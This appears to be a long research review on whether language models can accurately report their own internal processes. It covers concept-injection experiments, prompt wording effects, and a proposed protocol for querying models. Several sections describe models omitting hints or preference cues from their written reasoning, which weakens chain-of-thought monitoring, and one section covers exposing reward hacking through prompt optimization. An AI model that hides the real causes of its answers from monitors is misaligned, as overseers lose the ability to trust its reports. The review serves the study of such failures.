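In the psychology paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one experiment they review, people who feared snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds weren't heartbeats. But their answers about how frightened they were of snakes showed no sign of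 the change.

In another experiment, people wrote an essay against their own opinion and came to agree more with the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, unaware that it had changed.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their behaviour by reporting whatever seems like the sort of thing that would cause it, rather than by looking up the actual cause. On this account, their reports are correct only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argued that the participants might have responded to what the experimenters seemed to expect.

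Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, attributed much of the inaccuracy in people's self-reports to the questions they were asked. In their model, people can report what they are paying attention to because it is in short-term memory, but they have to infer an answer when asked about something they never paid attention to. Asking "How did you do these tasks?" after a long series of trials practically invites people to theorize. People give better reports when they think aloud during a task, and this doesn't alter their thinking as long as they only put into words what they are already attending to. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) compared reports made during and after decision-making and found that those made during it generally revealed more about the steps.

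Claude's account of the sum fits both theories quite well. Carrying is a plausible way to get 95, so Nisbett and Wilson would expect the model to name it. Ericsson and Simon note that practice makes the steps of a task automatic, leaving few to report. Language models also seem to run much of their automatic computation outside the J-space.

A person who describes carrying when explaining how they add has usually learned to add that way, from a teacher who taught the method and its description together. The model learned the description from people but learned its method separately. When people guess at the causes of their behaviour, their theories are at least about people, but the model's theory is also about people rather than about models.

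The advice to think aloud doesn't transfer well to models either. One reason to ask people early is that they forget their intermediate thoughts, but a model's stored activations don't fade. Writing out the carrying before the answer may also change Claude's method, so that it does add by carrying, just as naming the spider first turns a hidden step into a written one.

### Hints that change the answer but not the explanation

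Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is complete without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete account of the reasoning should mention the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that hints changed models' answers without appearing in the models' explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed the hint.

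Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found that they acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. How a model was trained predicted its rate better than its size did. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to a user's opinion (53.9%). These figures depend on how the responses are classified, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

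More recent work has moved from quiz questions to information that AI agents come across while working. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, clues about a user's preferences. For example, a model might learn that a user is conservative and then be asked to discuss a vote on resettling refugees. The clue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it came in the user's message or through a tool.

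The researchers looked only at answers that followed the preference, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. This is a stricter test than whether the reasoning mentions the clue. Every model recorded the decision less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material, and less often when the clue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. This second gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Out of all the cases with a clue, models also followed the preference without recording the decision more often when the clue came through a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points.

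*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) found that casual, irrelevant details changed the answers of seven reasoning models, including three from the Claude 4.5 family, often without appearing in the models' reasoning.

Training for correct answers may make such omissions more common. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that reinforcement learning which rewards only correctness lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stays the same. A likely reason is that a model gets the same reward whether or not it mentions what helped it.

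Anthropic gave a more favourable assessment of its own Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, judging the model's written reasoning to be a good reflection of how the model then behaved. This is compatible with the results on hints, because reasoning that ends in "so I'll choose B" correctly predicts the answer even if it leaves out what made the model choose B.

### Three kinds of failure

When an explanation leaves out the real cause, the model may be unable to access that cause, may have access but not report it, or may give whatever explanation sounds right. These failures look alike in the text of the explanation but need different fixes.

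#### The step is not accessible

The early checkpoint in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment, for example, apparently stored the preferences too late in the network for its reports to draw on them. Asking more insistently wouldn't help, because the model itself would have to change. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) is one attempt to find out whether training can make that change.

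A step can be inaccessible in this sense even if a probe finds it easily. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. None did better than chance. In two of the models, a probe detected the alteration with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, and could still detect it at the last layer before the answer. A model fine-tuned for this kind of report was almost always right. Without that training, the models could not use the information they contained to report the change.

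#### The step is accessible but the model doesn't report it

Young counted keywords that acknowledge the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. The models had already mentioned the hint in their reasoning, so they had access to it when they answered. Young suggests that they suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. In either case, a user who reads only the answer could probably learn more by asking the model about its reasoning.

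It is less clear whether the models in the preference study had access to what influenced their answers. Most of them took a separate test and identified the preference behind a clue more than 80% of the time. But a model can identify a user as conservative without detecting that this changed its answer. Nisbett and Wilson made the same distinction for people, who may notice an influence and their own response but miss the connection between them.

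There are also borderline cases. One of Ferrara's models always gave the same yes-or-no answer about whether its activations had been altered, but it expressed less confidence in that answer when they had been.

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that, before a model had written any reasoning, probes could predict whether it would use a hint. The probes predicted this as well as a second model that read the whole text. As with Ferrara's probes, this doesn't mean the model could have reported the hint's influence.

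#### The report follows what sounds right

Here the explanation comes from what people usually say, and the model would give it whatever had happened inside. Lindsey warns that apparent introspection is often an illusion because the training data contain many examples of people introspecting. A model's self-criticism can be as uninformative as its self-justification. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers told six leading models the correct answers after a guessing task and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models attributed their mistakes to the text or the setup only four times in 603 sessions, but the model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

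The way to detect this failure is to ask for the same explanation from a model that lacks the process it describes. Ryd and colleagues did this by asking untrained models for the addition rule.

The failures can also occur together. A model that can't access its method still has to answer when a user asks about it, and the standard explanation is the most likely answer. This probably happened with 36 + 59, but we can't be sure from the transcript. Claude may have had no access to its estimate of "near 92", or it may have been able to report the estimate but given the school method because people normally answer that way.

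## How the wording and timing of the prompt change the report

A different question might have led Claude 3.5 Haiku to report its rough estimate of "near 92" instead of the school method, if it could report the estimate at all. But a question that suggests parallel estimates could also lead a model to claim them when it had made none. To tell whether a prompt helps a model report an internal state or leads it to claim one it doesn't have, researchers have to test the prompt both when the state is present and when it is absent, and count false reports as well as true ones.

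### When to ask, and how soon to expect an answer

A question asked before a task can change how the model does it, as in the line-length test. One asked afterwards can't alter the earlier activations, but it may lead the model to work out the step again. If the question is asked several times in one conversation, the model can also read its previous reports and stay consistent with them. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) avoided this in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*. They generated 40 complete conversations between a simulated user and a small open model, LLaMA-3.2-3B. Then they copied each conversation up to each turn and added a single question to each copy, so the model never saw its other answers. They also measured the model's internal state on the text before the question, so the question can't have created the state they compared with the answer.

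A model can answer at once or reason in writing first. Written reasoning gives it more forward passes in which to read its stored activations, but it can also draw conclusions from what it writes. If a model reasons first when asked about Dallas, it will probably write that Dallas is in Texas and then report that it used Texas. It makes sense to ask for an immediate answer in one copy of the conversation and a reasoned answer in another. If the two differ, the reasoning may have improved the model's access to its hidden state, or it may have let the model work out the step again. Distinguishing these explanations requires a case where the text gives no clue to the hidden state.

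### Asking about a concept planted earlier

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues built such a case with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They fixed the text of the conversation in advance.

1. The user's first message explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations. The model's reply is an empty pair of brackets.
2. While the model processes these two messages, the researchers steer layers 21 to 42 towards a concept, such as cats.
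3. They stop steering and keep the stored keys and values.
4. The second user message asks, "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" The researchers start the model's reply with "The answer is".
5. They read the probability that the next word is "yes".

The control run is the same but without steering. Since the text is identical in both runs, any difference has to come from the stored activations.

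With this prompt, the planted concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document to the first message that explains how later tokens can read stored activations and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's study. With the document, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without a planted concept and 39.9% with one, averaged over nine concepts.

The document is plainly leading. It begins by telling the model that, contrary to what it may have heard, it can introspect. But the control run used the same document, so suggestion alone can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 39.9%. Even the shorter prompt contains the sentence "A concept has been injected into this message", which is false in the control run, yet the model almost always answered "no" there.

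#### What the document contributes

The work began as a blog post, vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, which compared several versions of the prompt. The table shows the probability of "yes" when the planted concept was "cat". The last column is the second percentage divided by the first.

| Text added to the first message | Nothing planted | "Cat" planted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 0.52% | 3.5 |
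| Document on introspection | 0.76% | 53.1% | 70 |
| Same document, but the prompt gives the wrong location for the injection | 3.3% | 22.3% | 7 |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% | 210 |

The document produced by far the most hits. Some of the gain may come from its length, because the researchers steer the model over the whole first message, and a longer message stores the concept at more positions. The filler, which controls for length, had a much smaller effect. However, a "yes" was most trustworthy with the filler, where it was 210 times as likely with the concept as without it. Giving the wrong location led to fewer hits and more false alarms.

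These experiments don't show how the document helps. It is in the first message, at the positions where the researchers plant the concept, so it could affect both what the model stores and how it later answers. Moving the document to the second message, after the steering has stopped, would separate the two effects.

### Wordings that raise hits and wordings that raise false alarms

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested 24 prompts by combining four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of background text. One description was correct, one falsely said the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights, one was vague, and one was poetic. The background was the document on introspection, a poetic text about attention, a cheerful text about gardening, a history of introspection in psychology, filler, or nothing.

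Each prompt's accuracy is the average of two rates, how often the model says "yes" when there is a planted concept and how often it says "no" when there isn't. Guessing gives 50%. The prompt with the correct description scored 50.1% without a document and 70% with the document on introspection. The one with the false description scored higher with that document, at 84%. The vague prompt asked, "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" and scored 68% without a document and 84% with the filler.

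This score alone is a poor basis for picking a prompt, because it doesn't show how often the model gives a false alarm. An accuracy of 84% means the hit rate is 68 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, but the false-alarm rate could be anything up to 32%. The correct description with the document on introspection scores only 70%, but its false-alarm rate is just 0.8%. Someone who plans to act on a "yes" might well prefer it.

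A bad prompt can make the report very misleading. The poetic background text includes advice to trust whatever stands out. Combined with the correct description, it raised the probability of "yes" to 47% when no concept was planted, and planting one lowered that probability.

The vague question also changes what counts as a false alarm. After a long text about gardening, gardening might well be salient to the model even in the control run, where nothing is injected. A "yes" there is wrong as a report of an injection but may still be accurate about the model's state.

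A prompt that works well for one model does not always work for another. The document on introspection, combined with the correct description, worked well on Qwen2.5-72B, which reached 88.6% accuracy. On Llama-3.3-70B, it cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the false-alarm rate rose to 97%.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tried seven wordings on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, this time with the steering still active during the answer. Three wordings gave moderate detection rates and no false alarms. The first was Lindsey's original question, which explains the experiment and states a 50% chance of an injection. The second added that if the model detected nothing, it could talk about a concept of its choice. Lindsey had designed this version in case models claim a detection just to mention the planted word. The third stated only a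 20% chance and asked the model to be cautious.

Two other wordings produced more false alarms and fewer hits. One gave the model hints, describing injections as "strong associations" or something "on the tip of your tongue". The other gave no explanation and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Lindsey had also tried an unexplained question, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", and got suggestive answers in only 2 of 50 trials. Explaining the experiment therefore seems to help, but describing what the model should notice seems to lead it to make things up.

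The role a model is given also affects its report. When Macar and colleagues asked Gemma for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, or framed the exchange as one between characters named Alice and Bob, Gemma made up reports. Lederman and Mahowald also found that results of this kind depend heavily on the prompt, although some detection remained after all their controls.

### Trained habits of denial

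The signal inside the network was much stronger than the 0.3% in the first Qwen experiment suggests. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to read the probability of "yes" at each layer. With a planted concept, this probability began to rise around layer 48, well after the steered layers, and came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

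Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider three possible explanations for the model's denials: the model may detect the concept but have learned in training to deny this, claims of introspection may be rare in the original training text, or the model may fall back on a cautious "no" when a question is unusual. The layer readings in the blog post give some reason to doubt the first explanation, because they suggest that the last layers suppress false reports as well as true ones. "Yes" also rose in the later layers when nothing had been planted, though less strongly, and the last two layers still suppressed it.

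Macar and colleagues tested the effect of trained denial by removing a direction in Gemma's activations that is involved in refusing requests. Detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. The model had evidently been able to detect many more injections than it reported.

The version of Gemma with no training as an assistant said "yes" in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one, so its answers didn't indicate whether there was an injection. OLMo 3.1 32B has public checkpoints from each stage of training, which let the researchers see when this changed. False alarms were still common after the model was trained to imitate good replies. They fell to nearly zero only after it was trained to prefer the better of two replies, which was also the first stage at which it actually detected injections.

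The training that gives a model the habit of saying "no" suppresses some true reports, but it also makes a "yes" more informative. A prompt that assures the model it can introspect may elicit a suppressed true report, as in Qwen-32B, or may only make the model less cautious about saying "yes", as in Llama-70B.

### How the form of the answer affects the result

#### Free text and prefilled openings

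A free-text answer lets the model describe something the researchers didn't anticipate. But someone then has to decide whether a vague answer counts as a detection, and the model can build on its own earlier sentences. A fixed format avoids both problems but can reduce detections. When Macar and colleagues required an answer in the form "Detection: Yes/No", Gemma 3 27B detected fewer injections, but the format didn't have that effect on Qwen3-235B.

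Researchers can also write the first words of the model's reply. Starting it with "The answer is" only stops the model from evading the question, while starting it with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" also stops it from answering "no". Macar and colleagues used the second opening to measure whether Gemma could name a concept that it might not otherwise have reported detecting.

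This opening produces a confident statement even when there is nothing to report. The experiments on vgel.me tried a similar opening after planting "cat". The probability of "cat" never rose above about 0.5% at any layer. The words that gained the most probability came from the prompt, such as "inject", "concept" and "thought". Anyone who read only the finished sentence would probably have mistaken one of these words for the model's report.

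#### Choosing from a list

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and asked which one they had planted. They shuffled the list each time, so a preference for a certain number couldn't produce the right answer, and the planted concept didn't make any particular digit more likely. The choices are logit-lens readings from layer 62, not answers the model gave. With the document on introspection, they carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the planted concept.

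The results differ widely between concepts. When the planted concept was programming, the reading was correct 99.7% of the time. This doesn't show near-perfect access, because the reading was "programming" in 43% of all cases. Because the researchers planted all nine concepts equally often, a reading of "programming" was right only about 26% of the time. When the planted concept was love, the reading was correct only 39% of the time, but a reading of "love" was right about 89% of the time.

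The calculation also leaves out the option "no injection", so it always yields a concept. It can therefore measure how well a model tells concepts apart, but not whether the model would have reported any of them.

#### Ratings and token probabilities

Martorell and Bianchi asked LLaMA-3.2-3B to rate itself from 0 to 9 on happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness. For each of these, they had found a direction in the activations that separates text written under opposite instructions, such as instructions to be happy or to be sad. They compared each rating with the position of the model's activations along the corresponding direction.

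The ratings themselves were nearly useless. When the researchers always took the most probable digit, the model used on average only one to four different values per quality, and it often gave the same number in every conversation. So they used the probabilities of all ten digits instead:

expected rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

Suppose the model gives 7 a probability of 90% and 8 a probability of 10% in one conversation, and 60% and 40% in another. It answers "7" both times, but the expected ratings are 7.1 and 7.4. Expected ratings calculated this way did follow the internal measure, with rank correlations from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. Random directions gave correlations between −0.11 and 0.17.

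Such a correlation could also arise without any access to the earlier state. A lively conversation moves the model's activations towards "interested", and the model can also infer from the text that a high rating for interest is appropriate. Steering the model along the relevant direction also shifted its ratings, which is better evidence of access. But as in Lindsey's "love" example, the steering might have raised the rating directly.

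Reading probabilities also takes far less computation than sampling, since researchers would need thousands of sampled answers to see the difference between 0.15% and 0.52%. But such small shifts can have many causes. In the Qwen experiment, planting a concept changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points for questions with clear answers, such as whether the Earth is a planet. For questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the shift was as large as 25.8 points. With several of the prompts, the shift for these questions was larger than the shift for the question about injected thoughts.

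The effect depends on a meaningful concept, because random noise of the same strength moved the answer about injections by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. But a planted concept can apparently shift any answer the model is unsure of, whether or not the question is about the model. And a model that answers "no" 99.5% of the time gives its user no information, even if the remaining 0.5% is informative to a researcher.

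### A thousand self-observations in a row

Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, tried to get past trained answers by asking the model for 1,000 numbered "pulls", each examining what happens when the model processes the question "what are you?" The prompt tells the model that something may activate or nothing may, and asks it to invent words for anything it finds. The model can finish with one word that sums up the process, or with nothing. Dadfar reasons that a model can't keep up its trained responses for a thousand steps, so what remains should reveal more about its processing.

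Dadfar then looked for links between the invented vocabulary and the activations of Llama 3.1 70B. Over 50 runs, the model used words like "loop" and "recursive" more often when its activations stayed closer in size from one token to the next, with a correlation of 0.44. In 25 texts about things like roller coasters and knitting, the model used such words about nine times as often as in those runs, but the correlation was only 0.05.

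This result is interesting, but there is reason to doubt that the model was reporting its activations. A run that repeats itself tends to have similar activations from token to token, so "loop" could match the activations even if the model inferred it from its own repetitive text. The essays about roller coasters don't rule this out, because they weren't lists of a thousand short entries. A better control would ask for 1,000 observations about a roller coaster.

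The word "pull", which only names the steps, had a correlation of 0.40 with the same measure, almost as high as "loop". The difference between the two correlations for "loop" could also be due to chance. With 50 runs in one group and 25 in the other, a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.10. The contrast was clearer in Qwen2.5-32B, where words like "mirror" had a correlation of 0.62 with slow fluctuations in activation size during self-examination and −0.09 in descriptive texts. But Dadfar didn't test that link by steering the model, and the same objection about the form of the text applies to it.

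The prompt's framing influenced the report more than any of Dadfar's changes to the activations did. In tests on Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, all 34 runs with a neutral prompt ended on words such as "WONDERING" or "PRESENCE". When the prompt said that the model was just processing, 91% of 37 runs ended on mechanical words such as "PROCESS". In Llama 70B, changing the framing affected the vocabulary about twice as much as steering the activations did.

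Some of the observations are also false if taken literally. One Llama run includes the observation "a brief pause in my processing", but the network runs through the same layers for every token. The thousand observations also aren't independent samples, since the model writes each one after reading the earlier ones. Dadfar acknowledges that a link between words and activations doesn't establish self-knowledge. Asking many separate copies of the model a single question about a specific hidden step, such as a planned rhyme, would give much clearer evidence about that step.

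### Letting another model search for the prompt

Researchers can have software search for a prompt instead of writing one by hand. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had one model do a task and a second, more capable model improve its instructions. The second model receives the current instructions, the answers and their scores, then writes a new version of the instructions. If the new version scores better, it joins a pool of candidates for further changes.

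In one of the tasks, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the scoring rewarded choosing that answer. The search produced instructions that openly told the model to follow the hints. Across three tasks with flawed scoring, prompts that often led the model to exploit the flaw usually described the exploit in plain language. They did so more consistently than the written reasoning of models that had learned the exploit through reinforcement learning. When another model deleted the sentences describing the exploit from the prompts, the behavior became less common.

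The result is a readable rule for something a model can do without writing any steps. But a different model works out the rule from examples and scores, much as a person would, and the model that does the task reports nothing about itself. In one version, Biddulph and Carroll also showed the rule-writing model the answers of a model trained on the task. The prompt then describes what the trained model does, but the description still comes from another model.

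A rule can also produce the right answers without being the rule the trained model uses. If we applied this method to addition, the best instructions might well describe the method taught in school, which isn't what researchers found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The search might also quickly find the subtraction rule that Ryd and colleagues' models couldn't state for the lookup task. This would help anyone who wants to know what the task rewards, but it wouldn't show whether the model can report the rule.

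The search can also miss faults. In an early version of a word puzzle, the model rarely criticized its own answers whatever its instructions were, so the optimized prompts didn't need to mention this fault. In rare cases, a prompt produced the unwanted behavior without describing it. In most of the searches, the optimizing model was also told to look for loopholes, because it seemed to avoid suggesting them otherwise.

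### How often a positive report is true

A model that detects a state 40% of the time and gives a false alarm less than 1% of the time sounds trustworthy. Whether it is depends on how common the state is. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the share of cases in which the state is present, then

share of positive reports that are true = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose a company asks a model about some hidden state in 10,000 conversations, and the state is present in 100 of them. The table uses the rates for Qwen-32B with the document on introspection and for Gemma 3 27B after researchers removed the refusal direction.

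| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True reports | False reports | Positive reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 39.9% | 0.8% | 40 | 79 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.8% | 7.3% | 64 | 723 | 8% |

With Qwen, two out of three positive reports are false. Gemma finds more of the real cases but also produces more than 700 false reports. If the state were present in half of the conversations, 98% of Qwen's positive reports and 90% of Gemma's would be true, so an experiment with equal numbers of planted and control trials can make the same prompt look far better than it would be in use.

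Real performance could easily be worse. Naturally occurring states may be weaker than planted concepts, which would lower the hit rate. The 0.8% is the probability of "yes" for one fixed text, and other conversations could have very different rates. Even if a model gives no false alarms in 100 control trials, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean nearly 300 false reports in this example.

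If the wording of a question causes false alarms, asking it again doesn't help, because ten identical answers would show only that the wording has a consistent effect.

### A protocol for asking

The following steps combine the precautions from these experiments. Nobody has tested them together as a complete procedure.

1. **Finish the task first.** Don't mention self-report until the model has answered. Save the conversation at that point.
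2. **Ask each question in a fresh copy of the saved conversation.** The copy needs to run on the same model. A completely new conversation has no earlier state to report and is useful only as a control.
3. **Use neutral wording.** For the spider question, one could ask: "Did your answer depend on anything that neither of us had written? Answer yes, no or can't tell." Don't name the spider or tell the model what it can or can't introspect on. Ask what the unwritten item was in a separate copy.
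4. **Get the short answer first.** Collect explanations and written reasoning from other copies.
5. **Run matched controls.** Ask the same question after tasks where the answer should be "no", and ask unrelated questions with a clear answer. Give the transcript to a different model and see what it guesses. With access to the activations, change the hidden state while keeping the text the same. Without this last control, it's possible to catch a prompt that makes the model say "yes" to everything, but not to tell a report of the earlier state from a re-derivation.
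6. **Repeat every question.** Use the token probabilities if they are available, and otherwise sample many answers. Report how often each answer occurs, including "can't tell".
7. **Paraphrase.** Include versions where "no" is the answer that indicates a hidden step, and shuffle any list of options. A result that appears with only one wording is probably due to that wording.
8. **Measure the error rates on new cases.** Choose the prompt on one set of tasks and count its hits and false alarms on another. Then use the formula with a realistic estimate of how common the state is before acting on a positive report.

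## Tests in which researchers plant the state to be reported

Researchers can count true reports and false alarms only if they know which state was present. For a planned rhyme or a bridge entity, they have to rely on a tool's reading of the model, and when the reading and the report disagree, either could be wrong. Planting a state avoids this problem. If researchers add a representation of "bread" to a model's activations, they know what they added, where, and how strongly. They can also compare the report with one from a control run that uses the same text with nothing added.

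### How concept injection works

Most of these experiments follow the method that Lindsey used on Claude models.

1. **Extract a vector.** As in the soccer and rugby test, record the activation just before the reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for many other words. This leaves a vector *v* that stands for bread. Lindsey also made vectors from pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a text in capitals and a control text.
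2. **Choose a layer and a strength.** At the chosen layer, replace the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α is the strength. A weak injection may have no visible effect, and a strong one takes over the reply. With "vegetables" planted too strongly, a model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Researchers therefore try many combinations.
3. **Ask.** Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about. The injection starts just before the question and continues during the reply.
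4. **Run controls.** Ask the same question with nothing injected. Also inject the vector while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no", in case the injection makes the model say "yes" to everything.
5. **Score the reply.** Lindsey had another model check that the reply was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and claimed the detection before mentioning the concept.

The order in the last step matters because a model can discover a planted concept by reading its own text. After researchers injected "amphitheaters" in a late layer, one model first denied having any injected thought, then described its state as "my typical amphitheaters". It reported an injection only after writing that odd word, when anyone reading the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion.

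### What Lindsey found

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 met all the criteria in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected concepts at the best strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. It never claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection, and injecting concepts didn't make it say "yes" to unrelated questions more often. So it missed most injections even at the best settings, but its positive reports are hard to dismiss as guesses.

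In one failed trial, the model denied detecting an injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The planted concept was "ocean", which had affected the model's wording even though the model did not report detecting it.

Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It had much more trouble noticing random vectors, and detected only 9 out of 100 even when Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8. It detected concept vectors with their sign reversed about as well as normal ones, but the words it named for them followed no pattern. This was an early hint that noticing a change and identifying it might be separate abilities.

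In a second task, Lindsey planted an unrelated concept on the tokens of a sentence. One copy of the model had to say what word it was thinking about, and another had to repeat the sentence exactly. All the models could do both well above chance, so the planted concept hadn't replaced the sentence. But naming a planted word is weaker evidence than detecting it, because the vector can by itself make the model say the word, as in the "love" example.

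Lindsey also tested whether models can control an internal state instead of reporting it. While copying an unrelated sentence, models represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them than when told not to.

#### Did the model mean to say "bread"?

In the task most relevant to natural self-report, which doesn't mention injections, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant that word or whether it was an accident. The model usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

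Lindsey then planted a representation of "bread" in the model's activations on the tokens of the sentence, before the forced answer. Opus 4.1 described the word as unintended less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having said it. Planting a random other word, or planting "bread" after the answer, didn't have the same effect. The transcript was the same each time, so the model's judgement must have depended partly on its activations from before the word.

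The experiment doesn't show whether the model looked up what it had been about to say or worked out afresh whether "bread" was likely, using stored activations that now represent bread. But it shows how a grounded report can be false. Lindsey wrote the word, but the model claimed it as its own because Lindsey had also changed the state it relied on.

Planting the word had the most effect at a layer slightly past the middle of the network. The layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts was ineffective here, so Lindsey concludes that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of self-report. A high score on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on the others.

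### Ruling out a general "yes"

In smaller models, a "yes" may reflect a general push towards answering "yes" rather than a report of the injection. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, repeated the yes-or-no test on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how far an injection moved the model's scores from "NO" towards "YES". A strong injection in the first layer moved them by 3.19 points, which gave 97.3% accuracy after correcting for the model's usual preference for "NO". But the same injection moved the scores by 3.22 points on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

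The corrected accuracy also overstates how well the model answered. Without an injection, the model preferred "NO" by 3.96 points, which is more than the strongest shift, so on average it would still have answered "NO".

Lindsey found no such effect in a control test on Opus 4.1, although a moderate shift can go unnoticed when the question has an obvious answer. A better solution is to ask a question that can't be answered with "yes". Hahami and colleagues gave Llama ten numbered sentences, planted a concept in one of them, and asked which sentence it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they planted the concept in two sentences at different strengths, the model picked the sentence with the stronger one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

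Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after roughly the first third of the network. After an injection in the third layer, attention heads in the next layer already pointed to the right sentence, but the correct number emerged gradually over the layers after that. A later injection leaves too few layers for this, and the network also dampens the disturbance from layer to layer.

### Disturbances that have no meaning

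A concept vector makes a model more likely to talk about that concept, which complicates every test that uses one. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* by using disturbances with no content. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers in the activations to zero and scales up the rest. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each number. The researchers applied these disturbances at every layer, on the tokens of one sentence, in eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters.

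Given two sentences, every model could pick the disturbed one at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. The models might have picked the disturbed sentence whatever the question was, so the researchers also disturbed one of two sentences and asked a simple question, such as which was about animals. They limited later tests to disturbance strengths at which the models still answered at least 95% of these questions correctly.

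When the test used a single sentence and a yes-or-no question, no model claimed a disturbance in more than 12.6% of undisturbed cases. At the highest disturbance strength allowed, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. They rarely answered "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so the result in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't generalise to all open models.

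The hardest task was to say whether the disturbance was dropout or noise. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B got better at recognising both as the strength increased. Qwen3-32B strongly preferred the word "dropout". At the highest strength, it recognised 99% of the dropout cases but only 14.5% of the noise cases, so it was right about 57% of the time overall. When the labels were "masking" and "jitter" instead, it recognised 86.7% of the noise cases. None of 50 other pairs of labels, such as "X" and "Y", produced the same pattern.

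This result is surprising because it isn't obvious how a model could connect a random disturbance with the word for it. According to their technical reports, these models never encountered either disturbance in training. Fornasiere and colleagues say they don't have a full explanation. The result suggests that two models can report something about the kind of change as well as its presence, but this is much less than describing a step of reasoning.

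### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect an injection first and then guess what it was. They repeated Lindsey's main test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54% of its usable replies but named the right concept in only 1 to 14%. Neither model falsely reported one in the 30 to 50 control trials.

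Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong guess, and both models' wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should at least have been related to it.

Three further experiments separated detection from naming:

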